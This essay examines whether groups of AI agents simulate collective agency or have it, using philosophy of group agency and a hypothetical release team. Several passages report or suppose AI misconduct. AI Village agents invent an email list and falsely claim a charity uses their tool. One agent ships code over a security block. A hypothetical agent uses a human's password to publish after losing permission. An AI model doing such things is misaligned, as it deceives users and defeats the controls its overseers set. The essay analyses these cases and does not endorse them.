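# Whether distributed AI systems simulate collective agency or have it

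## What it would mean for a group of AI systems to be an agent

A distributed AI system consists of several AI components, usually agents that run separately, which exchange information and produce a joint result. In most current examples, each component is a running copy of a large language model, a program that produces text and, given suitable tools, can search the web, run code and edit files. One copy may plan the work while others carry out parts of it and others check the results. People describe such systems as they would human organisations, saying that the team decided to delay a release or that the system wants the tests to pass. If these descriptions were literally true, the group would have collective agency, a property philosophers have long debated in connection with companies, courts and states.

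Whether a group of AI systems is an agent matters in practice, because an engineer who inspected its members one at a time could miss a goal that only the group has. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, warn that several simpler AI systems might form, without anyone intending it, a collective agent whose capabilities and goals differ from those of every member. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence.

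### Agents, shared agency and group agents

Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a definition of an agent that applies to people, animals, machines and organisations alike. To count as an agent, a thing must meet at least three conditions:

- Some of its internal states represent the way things are. These are its beliefs, or something that does the work of beliefs.
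- Other states motivate it, by setting out the way it wants things to turn out. These are its desires or goals.
- It can act on its surroundings under the guidance of both, pursuing its goals in the light of what it represents as true.

List gives the example of a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The belief and the desire together explain why the person goes. Philosophers call such an agent "intentional". The term here refers to intentionality, the property of being about something, as the belief is about the tea, and has little to do with doing things on purpose.

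These conditions are minimal. They don't require consciousness, emotion or conscience, and List treats moral agency as a further, more demanding status. Legal standing is separate from both. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, notes that a corporation can own property and sue in its own name, while philosophers still disagree about whether it is a moral agent. "Agent" here always means List's minimal kind.

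Above that minimum, agents differ widely. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, including representation, planning, learning and autonomy. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has these capacities only to a small degree, but they see little reason not to call it an agent. They add that an organised group of agents may also be capable of agency in its own right. So a group of AI agents could have a little agency, over a narrow range of situations, rather than full agency or none.

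Most groups of agents are not themselves agents. List gives the example of the pedestrians on a street at a given moment. Each has beliefs and goals, but ascribing a belief or goal to the whole group would explain nothing.

Traders in the bond market, an example Philip Pettit has used, buy and sell for their own ends and have no procedure by which they could together adopt a goal or give one up. On this view the market is not an agent, although its effects are real and commentators say that it is nervous or that it has punished a government for its budget. Jørgensen and colleagues draw the line less firmly. They include a market of buyers and sellers among the groups that one might intuitively view as a single agent, even though the members want different things.

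*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Each wants to save the child, but nobody can or will try it alone. The obvious plan to everyone is to form a human chain into the water, and anyone who starts can count on enough others to join. They form the chain and save the child. This is shared agency, in which several agents act together on connected intentions.

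Pettit denies that this makes the bathers a group agent, meaning a group that is itself an agent with its own goals and representations. Nothing about the group's organisation tells us what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. An observer could only guess what plan some helpful individuals would have come up with.

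A corporation has procedures for working out how to pursue its purposes when circumstances change, and those procedures survive changes of staff. Pettit calls this a plan for making plans, and this kind of flexibility is the first of his tests for group agency. List also distinguishes group agency from joint action, which can contribute to group agency but is not sufficient for it. Workers on strike, or villagers who jointly provide a public good, cooperate and may share intentions, but he locates the agency in the individuals.

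### Two questions in one

To ask whether some AI agents "have collective agency" is to ask both whether the members act together and whether the group is itself a further agent. These questions can have different answers.

| Group | Do the members act together? | Is the group a further agent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians on a street | No | No |
| Traders in a bond market | No | No, though some would dispute it |
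| Bathers who save a child | Yes | No |
| Corporation | Yes, at least in part | Yes |
| Ant colony | Only mechanically | Yes |

Pettit accepts that ant colonies and hives act for discernible goals as a single organism does, although each insect does its part more or less automatically. He thinks people cannot form group agents this way. A human member has to go along with the group's requirements intentionally, even if unwillingly. It is unclear whether a language-model agent is more like the ant or the human member. It acts on instructions it did not choose, as the ant seems to, but it can also describe what the group is doing and adjust its own work to that description, as an employee would. If the ant is the better comparison, a group of AI agents could itself be an agent even if its members never act together in the way the bathers do.

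The division also applies when a group solves a problem that no member could have solved alone. Kirk Ludwig argues in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that saying the group solved it requires only that several agents brought about the outcome. He concludes that we can't infer from this, as people often do, that the group solved it as a thing in its own right.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a group of its models, one leading and others searching, outperformed a single copy of the leading model by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. Anthropic attributed the advantage of such systems mainly to their processing more text than one agent can. On a separate test of web browsing, the amount of text alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. So far, nothing in these results requires treating the group as an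 agent in its own right.

### The main kinds of distributed AI system

Distributed AI systems differ in how their members connect, and this affects where one would look for joint action or for a group's goals.

In the research system just mentioned, a coordinating agent splits the user's question into parts, saves its plan, and starts several workers in parallel, giving each an objective and a boundary. The workers search and report back, and the coordinating agent decides whether to send out more. In the version that Anthropic described in June 2025, only the coordinating agent held the overall plan. The workers could not coordinate with each other, and the coordinating agent could not steer them once they had started.

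Other systems have no member in charge. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) distinguishes centralised designs, decentralised ones, in which agents interact as equals, and hybrids of the two. In a typical debate among peers, each agent answers a question, reads the other answers and revises its own. In a vote, a fixed rule such as majority turns the separate answers into one.

Agents can also work together through shared files, without addressing each other. Each one reads a common record, does some work and writes the result back, and the next agent responds to the changed record. The fourth kind is a market, where each agent trades goods, services or computing time on its own behalf. A single system may fit more than one of these descriptions. The forum essay *A Phylogeny of Agents* imagines a fully automated firm that an observer could describe either as a market of ideas and goods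 or as one agent that maximises a single quantity. It argues that the firm could pursue what its owners intended under one description and fail to do so under the other.

The running example is a small software release team of six agents, with one coordinating agent, two coding agents and three reviewing agents. A user asks for a new version of a program. The coordinating agent divides the request into tasks and posts them on a shared task board. The coding agents claim tasks and write the changes, and the reviewing agents examine each finished change and vote on it. The coordinating agent then publishes the new version or sends the work back. All six may run on the same language model with different instructions.

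Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature of the company's coding product that comes close to this. One session leads and the others work independently. They share a list of tasks marked pending, in progress or completed, and a file lock stops two agents from claiming the same task at once. Each agent also has a file that serves as its mailbox, and users can define standing roles, such as security reviewer.

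Both questions apply to the release team. The coding and reviewing agents might act together, as the bathers do, or each might just finish its own task. The team itself might or might not be a seventh agent. If it is, the task board might hold its representations, and the user's request might be its goal. The board would have to guide what the team does, so that the team holds back the release when the board lists a failing test. Recording facts is not enough, since a wall calendar does that without being part of an agent. Disagreement among the reviewers would not settle whether the team is an agent, since List allows that the members of a group agent may disagree deeply about its direction.

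### Simulating agency and having it

In 2009 Pettit asked whether group agents replicate agency or merely simulate it. Here, a group simulates agency if it reproduces the outward pattern of agency without being an agent, and instantiates agency if it is an agent.

A computer model of a storm can reproduce the wind and rainfall in detail, but it is not a storm, because a storm is air and water in motion. A program that simulates a clerk adding up a column of figures, step by step, also adds up the column, because a calculation is any process that gets from the figures to the total by suitable steps, whatever carries them out. Much of the dispute about group agents, and about AI agents, is over whether agency is more like a storm or a calculation.

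Functionalism holds that being an agent depends on a system's organisation and behaviour, not on its material. On this view, agency is like calculation, in that simulating it amounts to doing it. List's three conditions suit functionalism because each concerns what a state does. He holds, as Fourie puts it, that biological, social and electronic "hardware" can all realise agency. Enactivists ground agency in the way a living thing maintains itself, so they treat it like a storm, which a simulation does not produce. Fourie cites Barandiaran and Almendros, who apply the self-maintenance standard to current language models and conclude that they are not agents.

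The phrase "merely simulates" also covers three different charges, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

One objection is that the system only depicts a group. Social scientists deliberately build systems that do this. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) describes language-model agents that take on roles and together imitate research teams or debates, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the usual purpose is to test hypotheses about human behaviour where real experiments would be difficult or costly. If six agents play a town council that votes to close a school, no school closes. The objection doesn't apply to the release team if its coordinating agent can really publish software. In a sealed test environment, the same six agents, with the same instructions and votes, would only depict a release. Even then they might share agency of another sort,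 as actors who play a jury put on a play together without being a jury.

A second charge is that the group behaves like an agent without the right internal organisation. Suppose the coordinating agent has decided, before the reviewers vote, to publish regardless of the result. If the reviewers happen to approve, the records will look just like those of a team that deliberates. Anthropic's documentation describes a small, real case. An agent that has to plan before it edits sends its plan to the lead for approval, and the software approves the plan on arrival, without the lead reviewing it. Someone reading the messages could easily think the lead had reviewed the plan.

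How much this charge matters depends on what agency requires. Jørgensen and colleagues treat the group as a black box and ascribe collective agency to it when one can predict its behaviour by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. On their approach, a sham vote counts against the team only if it would affect what the team does, for instance if the reviewers reject a change and it is released anyway. Others want to examine the group's internal workings. In the programme for a symposium on agency, IVADO (2026), a Montréal research consortium, asked whether adequate behaviour is enough or whether genuine agency depends on a system's internal states and mechanisms.

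Critics who make the third charge accept the group's behaviour and organisation but hold that it still lacks something, such as a mind. Manuel Velasquez made this argument about corporations, allowing them only as-if intentionality, the kind people ascribe to a thing because the description is convenient. No record of votes or releases would persuade these critics, but their argument depends on what they think is missing. If they hold that no machine has real goals, they must deny that any of the six members is an agent, which also rules out shared agency. A critic who accepts the six as agents and denies only that the team is a seventh needs a separate argument about what groups lack.

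## What AI groups share with human organisations

Anyone who accepts that a group's members are agents but doubts that the group is one has to say what the group is missing. Defenders of corporate agency often reply that nothing is missing if the group is organised in the right way. Peter French gave a classic version of this reply in 1979, arguing that a corporation acts through its internal decision structure. This structure consists of an organisational chart, which sets out who holds which post and who answers to whom, and a set of rules for when something that members do counts as a decision of the corporation. As Fourie summarises the argument, the structure subordinates and combines the intentions and acts of individual people into a corporate decision.

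Some of the rules are procedural. A committee's decision may need approval from the level above, and some decisions need approval at every level up to the top. Other rules require a decision to fit the company's basic policies before it counts as the company's own.

If three managers agree over lunch to buy a warehouse, they have only agreed among themselves. But if they vote for it at a proper meeting, the board approves, and the purchase fits company policy, then the company has decided to buy it. The company's structure lets us describe that vote both as three people raising their hands and as the company making a decision.

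French concluded that corporations are moral persons, a much stronger claim than that they are agents in List's minimal sense. Comparing AI groups with human organisations requires only the weaker claim.

### One task in the release team

Suppose a user asks the release team to fix a bug that sometimes corrupts saved files. Each step of the fix has an obvious counterpart in a company.

| Step | In the release team | In a company |
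| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigning work | The coordinating agent posts two tasks, a repair and a test that reproduces the bug, and each coding agent claims one | A manager divides a project among the staff |
| Reporting upward | Each coding agent marks its task complete and summarises what it changed | An engineer reports to the manager |
| Keeping records | The task board holds the status of each task and the test results | Staff keep minutes and project files |
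| Checking | The three reviewing agents examine the change and vote | Colleagues or auditors inspect the work |
| Authorising | After two approvals, the coordinating agent publishes the new version | A director signs off the release |

French's organisational chart corresponds to the permissions that determine who can post tasks, claim them, vote and publish. The rule that two approvals are enough combines three reviewers' separate votes into one result. Majority voting can produce paradoxes, but it is still the kind of rule French had in mind. The user's standing instructions, such as never to publish while a test is failing, correspond to company policy.

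We can also use the rules to identify what the team has not done. If a coding agent found the publishing password and released its own change, users would receive the same file as after a vote. On French's account, though, one member would have released the file without any decision by the team.

### Which differences matter

All six agents may be copies of one model. The team can still have a decision structure, just as a company with six identical employees could have an organisation chart and rules. But copies are worse at checking each other's work. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of error, all three reviewers may overlook it, so their three votes are little better evidence than one. Copies also make it harder to say how many agents there are, which is a separate question from how well they are organised.

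An operator can copy an agent's memory into a new agent, or wipe it between tasks. Companies survive a similar loss when their whole staff changes over the years, because new employees read the files and follow the procedures. The release team could also survive a wipe of every member's memory if the restarted agents read the task board and act on it. A board that no agent reads would count no more than the wall calendar, because only memory that the group uses bears on its agency.

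Language-model agents normally lack the pay, reputation and option of leaving that employees have. List's conditions for agency don't mention incentives, and an army can be well organised even if its conscripts cannot leave. (Whether members who cannot leave can make real commitments to each other is a question about shared agency.) But incentives do affect how well members do their jobs. A human reviewer who approves a bad release may lose the respect of colleagues, or the job, and so has a reason to check carefully even when nobody is watching. A reviewing agent has no such reason, so the team may have to rely on other checks, such as software that blocks publication until the tests pass.

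### Job titles and working roles

A prompt can assign an agent a role in one sentence, such as "you are the CEO". Employers also appoint people by telling them so, and the appointment becomes real through what follows, such as a budget, a set of keys, and staff who carry out instructions. Similarly, an agent's role is more than a label if it changes what the group does, by affecting which actions the agent can take or what happens when it takes them. One way to check whether a title is only a label is to delete it, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the group behaves differently.

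An agent's title can have some effect. An agent whose prompt describes it as a security reviewer will probably look harder for security flaws, which will change its reports. Whether this changes the group's behaviour depends on how the other agents and the software connecting them use those reports.

In 2023, researchers built several systems that imitated software companies. In ChatDev, agents with titles such as chief executive, programmer and tester designed, coded and tested software by talking to one another. MetaGPT added written procedures, and each agent handed a document, such as a list of requirements or a design, to the next. The titles made these systems look like companies, but the order of work and the documents would probably have organised the agents whatever their titles.

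*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a ChatDev agent ended a discussion without the agreement of the "CEO", whose title gave it no control over when the discussion ended. A change to fix this raised the system's success rate by 9.4%. The paper calls the fix a workflow change in one place and a better specification of roles in another, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a clearer label and how much from a working rule.

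A more recent case is closer to the release team. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs of groups built on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment for a different person or organisation. In one release task, the security agent found a malicious package and flagged it with the word BLOCK, but the release-engineer agent shipped the code anyway.

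The security agent had the right title and information, but its warning could not stop the release. In the same study's sealed-bid auctions, by contrast, the rules gave the sale to the highest authorised bid, so deceptive bidders lost to honest ones without anyone having to detect the deception. By this standard, the release team's reviewers have a working role only if a rejection holds back the new version.

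### The AI Village

AI Digest, which tracks what AI systems can do, runs the AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which groups of agents work on open-ended goals. Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* describes the launch in April 2025, when four agents were given a group chat and told to raise as much money for charity as they could.

Each agent in the AI Village has its own computer and memory, as Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*. After about 40 actions, it writes notes on what it wants to remember and starts a new session with them. When the notes grow too long, it condenses them. The organisers set most of the goals, usually a new one each week, and otherwise send perhaps one to four steering messages a week. An agent that wants to contact someone outside must ask the organisers first, but if they say no, it only receives a prompt telling it not to go ahead.

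The group has since grown. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, counted 27 agents running eight hours a day (*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*).

According to AI Digest's timeline of the project, the agents raised $1,984 in 38 days. They then set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They invented a 93-person email list, but about 25 people did come to a park to hear the story. Later they spent two weeks on an experiment with human subjects, collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed, and discovered that the experiment didn't include the conditions they meant to compare. A language model writes the timeline's summaries, which may contain errors. Until August 2025, members of the public could write in the group chat and sometimes helped agents that were stuck, so the agents don't deserve all the credit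 for the money or the event.

Kozobarich describes how coordination broke down among agents who wrote guides for newcomers but didn't point newcomers to them, and who recorded lessons they later had to relearn. In one planning session, a scavenger hunt grew within five minutes into a worldwide scheme with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. Kozobarich compares this with an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall. Hall's agents expanded a 200-word constitution to nearly 10,000 words and spent more time debating procedure than making policy, and the added rules did not make them better at deciding.

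The agents could make group decisions and keep to them. In a game with secret saboteurs, one agent claimed to find a coded message in the indentation of GPT-5's code. There was no message, but the others voted GPT-5 out. After another vote, a human organiser explained that the removed agent had suffered a real technical fault, but the agents let their decision stand. In French's terms, these votes were working rules, because they turned the acts of several members into an outcome for the group, even when that outcome was foolish.

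Another episode helps to distinguish bad judgement from a lack of agency. The agents built a tool to help people check whether they qualified for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as evidence that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer was using it to check more than 100 million possible beneficiaries.

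Although this claim was false, it guided what the agents did, as a belief does on List's account. That makes it better evidence of agency than the guides for newcomers, which may have been accurate but went unread and had no effect on what the agents did. It is still weak evidence that the group was an agent, because each agent keeps its own memory, and several agents can share a false belief without the group holding it.

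### Why groups of agents fail

Cemri and colleagues looked for patterns in such failures. Six human experts examined records of agents at work and identified 14 types of failure. A language model was then tested on applying these types, and its labels agreed with the experts' 94% of the time. It went on to label a larger collection of 1,642 records from seven systems, which failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks.

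About 44% of the failures came from the design of the system, such as when agents repeated work or kept going when they should have stopped. Another 32% or so arose between agents, when one ignored another's message or didn't request clarification of an unclear instruction. The remaining 24% were checking failures, in which agents stopped too early, checked too little or approved incorrect work.

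These systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which newer models have overtaken, so the failure rates are out of date, but some of the faults have persisted. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the list of faults to agents that can consult a stronger model, and found that ignored input and incorrect checking were the most common errors. On real software repair tasks, agents often ignored the advice if they had not chosen when to ask for it.

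Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Some agents reran calculations, but they took statements about the world on trust. Such statements were checked only where the system forced it, for example by comparing two results automatically. The researchers relied heavily on automated labelling, and they make claims only about which failures occur, not how often. Their agents also served different parties and could not see each other's files, which makes checking harder than it would be in the release team. The result still fits the point about incentives, which is that the structure has to make agents check each other's claims if they don't do so unprompted.

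People in companies also ignore manuals and overrule safety officers. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), failures in groups of AI agents often mirror those of human teams, but can be more common. So these failures show that an AI group lacks a decision structure only if they are so common that the official procedure makes no difference to what the group does.

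Some evidence suggests that the way a group of agents is organised affects what it concludes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares different ways of organising agents that estimate the probability of events. In one case, agents criticised each other's estimates, and the minority abandoned a correct view under the criticism. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found any evidence. The paper suggests that one could predict such failures from the way a group is set up, though it relies on a handful of cases.

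*Towards a Science of Collective AI* proposes a more general measure of what organisation contributes. It divides the performance of the group, Φ_M, by the best performance of a single agent with the same total budget, Φ_S:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

If Γ is greater than 1, the group does better than its extra computing alone would explain. A high Γ would rule out the suggestion that the organisation is only for show. Γ isn't a test of agency, though, because a committee can make decisions as a group even when its best member would have made better ones alone.

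### The argument from structure

The case for treating AI groups like corporations can be put as a short argument:

- Corporations are agents because of their internal decision structure.
- Some AI groups have an internal decision structure of the same kind.
- Therefore those AI groups are agents.

The conclusion follows only if "because" means that the structure is sufficient. Velasquez denies that corporations are agents. As Fourie reports, he holds that actions always originate in the members, and that a corporation carries out their intentions, even if it also shapes them. H. D. Lewis argued shortly after the Second World War that only individuals act, so that talk of collective action is at most shorthand for many individual acts. Someone who agrees with Velasquez or Lewis can reject the argument regardless of how AI systems work.

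List answers that firms, courts and states really are agents, because our social-scientific theories represent them as agents with goals and we could not otherwise explain what they do. But his view puts less weight on structure. An organisation chart matters if it helps produce a group whose behaviour we need goals and beliefs to explain. Pettit likewise asks for flexibility when circumstances change. Both can accept that organised groups are sometimes agents without concluding that the release team is one just because it has a chart and a voting rule.

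Others could accept French's account of corporations but deny that AI groups have the same kind of structure. French described a way of combining people's intentions, and if language-model agents have no intentions, a vote among them has none to combine. A functionalist would reply that an agent does a reviewer's job if it examines changes and casts votes that count, whatever it is made of.

Enactivists say that structure is not enough for agency for a different reason: they require an agent to set its own boundary instead of having an observer draw one. An operator sets the release team's boundary by choosing its six agents. But founders and managers also decide who belongs to a company, so an enactivist who accepts corporate agency would have to explain why human members make the difference.

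Early critics of French objected that a company's official structure often doesn't match how it really makes decisions. The same doubt applies to AI groups, as the security agent's ignored warning shows, but it is easier to investigate in them. An engineer can restart the release team from the same point many times, change only the reviewers' votes, and see whether the release changes, which nobody can do with a company. If the new version goes out however the reviewers vote, the team doesn't make decisions the way its official structure describes, and French's argument fails for that team. If the votes do control the release, the team has at least the outward form of what French described. The remaining dispute is whether its members have intentions to combine and whether such a structure is enough to make a group an agent.

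## Reliable pursuit of goals

If a team's vote controls a release, the team has a working procedure for making decisions, but those decisions may not serve a goal. The members of a club could draw their plans from a hat and faithfully carry out each one, but nobody could explain what the club did by saying what it wanted. Functionalists therefore look at whether a system, across many different situations, acts in ways that would achieve its goals if its representations were true.

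Pettit illustrates this with a robot that stands objects upright on a table. To do this in different situations, the robot has to register where each object is. Its perceptions change its internal state, which then guides its movements until the object is upright. The robot may misjudge an object's position in bad lighting, or knock an object near the edge onto the floor. Such mistakes don't count against its having a goal, because we can explain them as a wrong representation or a clumsy attempt.

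Suppose the release team's goal is to publish a version that contains the requested change and passes its tests. We would then expect the team to rely on its task board even when the board is wrong, so it would publish a broken version if the board listed a failing test as passing.

We can learn little about a team's goal from one successful release. A team that only wanted to meet a Friday deadline would publish when the tests pass, and so would a team that wanted to release working software. To tell these goals apart, we would have to see what the team does when a test fails on Friday afternoon.

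On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict by treating it as an agent is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues formalise this behavioural view. List prefers a stronger, realist view, on which a thing is an agent because it has goals and representations, and successful prediction is good evidence that it has them. Dennett and List would usually agree on whether a system is an agent, but they could disagree when something outside the system produces its behaviour.

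### Pettit's three tests

A system can show the pattern for a while by luck, or because its surroundings happen to suit it. Pettit sets three tests to exclude such cases:

- **Intelligible failure.** When the system fails, we can find a cause for the failure, and it isn't just random.
- **Change of situation.** The pattern continues when circumstances change.
- **Change of realisation.** The pattern continues when the internal states or parts that produce it change.

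The test of intelligible failure excludes systems that succeed by chance. An email filter that marked messages as junk at random would catch some junk, but nothing would have gone wrong when it missed some, because it was never tracking junk. A thermostat passes the test. If it leaves a cold room unheated, a lamp may be warming its sensor.

*The Hot Mess of AI* offers a way to measure something close to this. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides the errors of AI models into two parts:

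Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the systematic part of the error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Variance is the inconsistent part, such as choosing a different answer on each attempt. Suppose a program has 10 failing tests and we ask an agent several times how many there are. If it always says 13, its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 9. If it says 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its average is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance and mean squared error are both 9. We would look for a cause in the first case, such as the agent counting three skipped tests as failures, but there may be no such cause to find in the second.

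Consistent mistakes may be more worrying than scattered ones, but they are better evidence of a goal. A team that always publishes too early, for example, may be pursuing speed. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that models' errors on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety tests became less consistent the longer the models reasoned. That suggests a single model could show weaker evidence of a goal in long tasks, the kind people give to teams.

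Combining several attempts made the errors more consistent, so a group might pass this test more easily than its members do. If each of three reviewers wrongly approves a bad change 20% of the time, at random and independently, a majority will approve it only about 10% of the time. Copies of one model gain less from voting because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Variance is only a rough guide to whether failures are intelligible. If a testing service is down on some days, the team's results will vary, but the outages explain why. An engineer would have to investigate the failures as well as count them.

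### The wasp and the thermostat

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of a pattern that breaks when the situation changes. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the mouth of her burrow, goes inside as if to check it, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the popular story, she can repeat this forty times. If her goal were to get the cricket into the burrow, she should at some point pull it in without checking again.

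The story is misleading about wasps. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre. Fabre reported the result in 1879, but he also found another colony of the same species in which the wasps soon dragged the cricket straight in. In a study published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

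The repeated visit may also be useful. Some wasps go inside to turn round, and Brockmann thought that going back in was almost certainly a response to prey that gets stuck in the burrow. Keijzer also describes a related species that tends several nests at once. In a single inspection, the wasp checks the larva and the remaining food, and what she finds affects how much she brings to that nest for the rest of the day and even the next. So an animal's response to one disturbance is not enough to show that it has no goals, and the same caution applies to an AI team that gets stuck in a loop.

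A thermostat deals well with one kind of change. It turns on the heating when the room cools, whatever the weather. But if someone leaves a window open, it keeps the heating on but can't close the window.

The thermostat also does badly on the test of changed realisation. A commuter who first used a map to get to work may later know the route by heart. She still gets to work, though different mental states guide her, and if she forgets a turning she can ask someone. But if the metal strip in an old thermostat breaks, no other part takes over.

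If a repairer replaced a thermostat's bimetallic strip with an electronic sensor, the thermostat would work as before. So it is only weak evidence of agency if a system keeps working after a part is replaced with one that does the same job. The evidence is stronger if the rest of the system adjusts when a part is missing or works differently.

Ascribing goals to a system becomes useful when it has many ways to reach the same result and picks one that suits the circumstances. By contrast, saying that a thermostat wants the room at 19 degrees explains almost nothing more than saying that it switches on below 19. Some people would still call the thermostat a very simple agent, and if agency comes in degrees, it matters little whether we use the word.

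### Testing the release team

An engineer could run each test on the release team. She would first write down the goal she thinks the team has, such as publishing only versions that pass their tests, and at least one rival goal, such as publishing as fast as possible. She would then run the team many times from the same starting point, changing one thing at a time.

| What the engineer changes | Result that counts for agency | Result that counts against |
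|---|---|---|
| Nothing; she repeats the same task | Failures have causes she can find, such as an out-of-date task board | Failures vary from run to run for no reason she can find |
| The model behind one member | The others adjust to the new member's habits, and the team still holds back broken versions | The team starts to publish broken versions, although the new member can do its job |
| The number of members; she removes a coding agent | The other coding agent takes over its tasks | The tasks stay unclaimed, and the team publishes without them |
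| The wording of the task | Requests that mean the same lead to the same standard of release | A change of phrasing changes what the team treats as good enough |
| The codebase | The team finds out how the new project runs its tests, and applies the same standard | The team repeats commands that only worked on the old project |
| The usual method; she switches off the testing service | The team runs the tests another way, or holds the release and tells the user | The team retries forever, or publishes an untested version |

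The team should respond to a change in what its instructions mean, even when most of the words stay the same. If the engineer changes "publish only if the tests pass" to "publish even if the tests fail", the team should behave differently. A team that ignored this change would be as hard to explain by its goals as one that reacted to every choice of synonym.

She also has to distinguish a loss of ability from a loss of the goal. A weaker coding agent may never fix the bug. If the team keeps sending the agent's changes back and publishes nothing, the team is still pursuing the goal but failing. If it publishes the broken version because nobody could do better, its goal was probably something else.

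When a team gets round an obstacle, that is evidence of agency but not of good conduct. Suppose the engineer removes the team's permission to publish, and a coding agent finds a human's password and publishes anyway. The team has pursued its goal flexibly, even though it has disobeyed the people who set that goal.

It is harder to tell whether the goal belongs to the team or to one of its members. Suppose the team normally holds back 19 of every 20 broken versions. If it still holds back about 18 after the engineer replaces any one member, the standard doesn't depend on a particular agent. If the number drops to 5 when she replaces the coordinating agent but barely changes when she replaces any other member, the coordinating agent was probably the one keeping to the standard, and the others were helping it. Success on every row of the table would then be evidence of the coordinating agent's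 agency rather than the team's.

Even when no single member matters much, all six might separately aim to pass tests because they share a model or were instructed to. The experiments are stronger evidence that the team itself has a goal when its behaviour depends on how the members are connected. For example, the team may reliably apply a release standard that no single reviewer fully knows.

### Marionettes and look-up tables

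A system could also pass all these tests because someone outside it controls its behaviour. For example, a lifelike marionette could walk, shop and chat while a distant operator directs each movement by radio. Its behaviour would fit the pattern perfectly, but the goals and representations that explain it would be the operator's.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes the other case of outside rigging, a machine that looks up every response in a table. People would list every possible hour-long typed conversation, keep those in which one party always replies sensibly, and store them in the machine. Each time you typed a line, the machine would find a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and print the reply that comes next. It would seem to be an intelligent partner, although it only searches a list.

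Block concluded that two systems could behave alike in all actual and possible situations, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because they process information differently. This is a serious problem for a pure behaviourist. One reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's lookup-table machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this. If that is right, careful enough observation would show that the machine isn't intelligent, and we wouldn't need a separate rule to exclude lookup tables.

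The test of changed realisation gives a functionalist another way to exclude the table. If someone deletes one entry, the machine loses its response to that conversation, and no other part can reconstruct it. The test requires looking inside the machine, so List and Pettit can use it, but someone who judges by behaviour alone cannot.

No real team could work entirely by look-up. If 300 separate yes-or-no facts could affect a release, a complete table would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Partial look-up is a more realistic worry, because a language model's training data may have included a well-known bug and its repair, and the model may reproduce the repair without working anything out. The engineer should therefore choose a new codebase that has never been public.

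A written workflow can raise the same worry. If an engineer has coded what the team does in each of twenty situations, the team's good behaviour in them mostly reflects her foresight. A situation she hadn't planned for would be a better test.

### Whether the user or the coordinating agent pulls the strings

The release team gets its goal from a user's prompt, but the prompt doesn't control each step the way a puppeteer controls a marionette. A prompt such as "fix the bug that corrupts saved files" leaves almost everything open. The user doesn't know which file contains the fault, or that a test will fail on the way, so the team has to find these things out and adjust to them.

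List makes a similar point about the designers of AI systems. Parents help make their children who they are, but an adult is a separate agent from her parents. Likewise, someone can be part of an AI system's causal history without being the one who acts when it acts. The marionette is different because its operator, rather than its own internal states, determines its movements as it goes along. The release team would be much more like a marionette if the user read every message and rewrote the ones she disliked.

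The engineer can test for this by having the user go offline after the first request. If the team still responds sensibly to failing tests and missing files, the user wasn't controlling it. If it stalls at each decision or drifts from the task until she returns, she was supplying at least some of the agency.

Pettit holds that a group becomes a corporate person when its members commit to reasoning as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out that it is hard to see how a collection of people could do this unless it were already an agent. AI teams may avoid this problem because an engineer can set up their procedures from outside. It would be odd to count this against a team's agency, since a founder can also write a company's rules before it has any staff.

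The coordinating agent is a different case because it belongs to the team. List distinguishes the designers of an AI system, who cause it to be as it is, from the members of a group, who make it up. An influential member, like a powerful chief executive, is not rigging the group from outside. But if the coordinating agent decides everything and the other five carry out its instructions, they are more like its tools, and we can explain the whole team's behaviour by the coordinating agent's goals.

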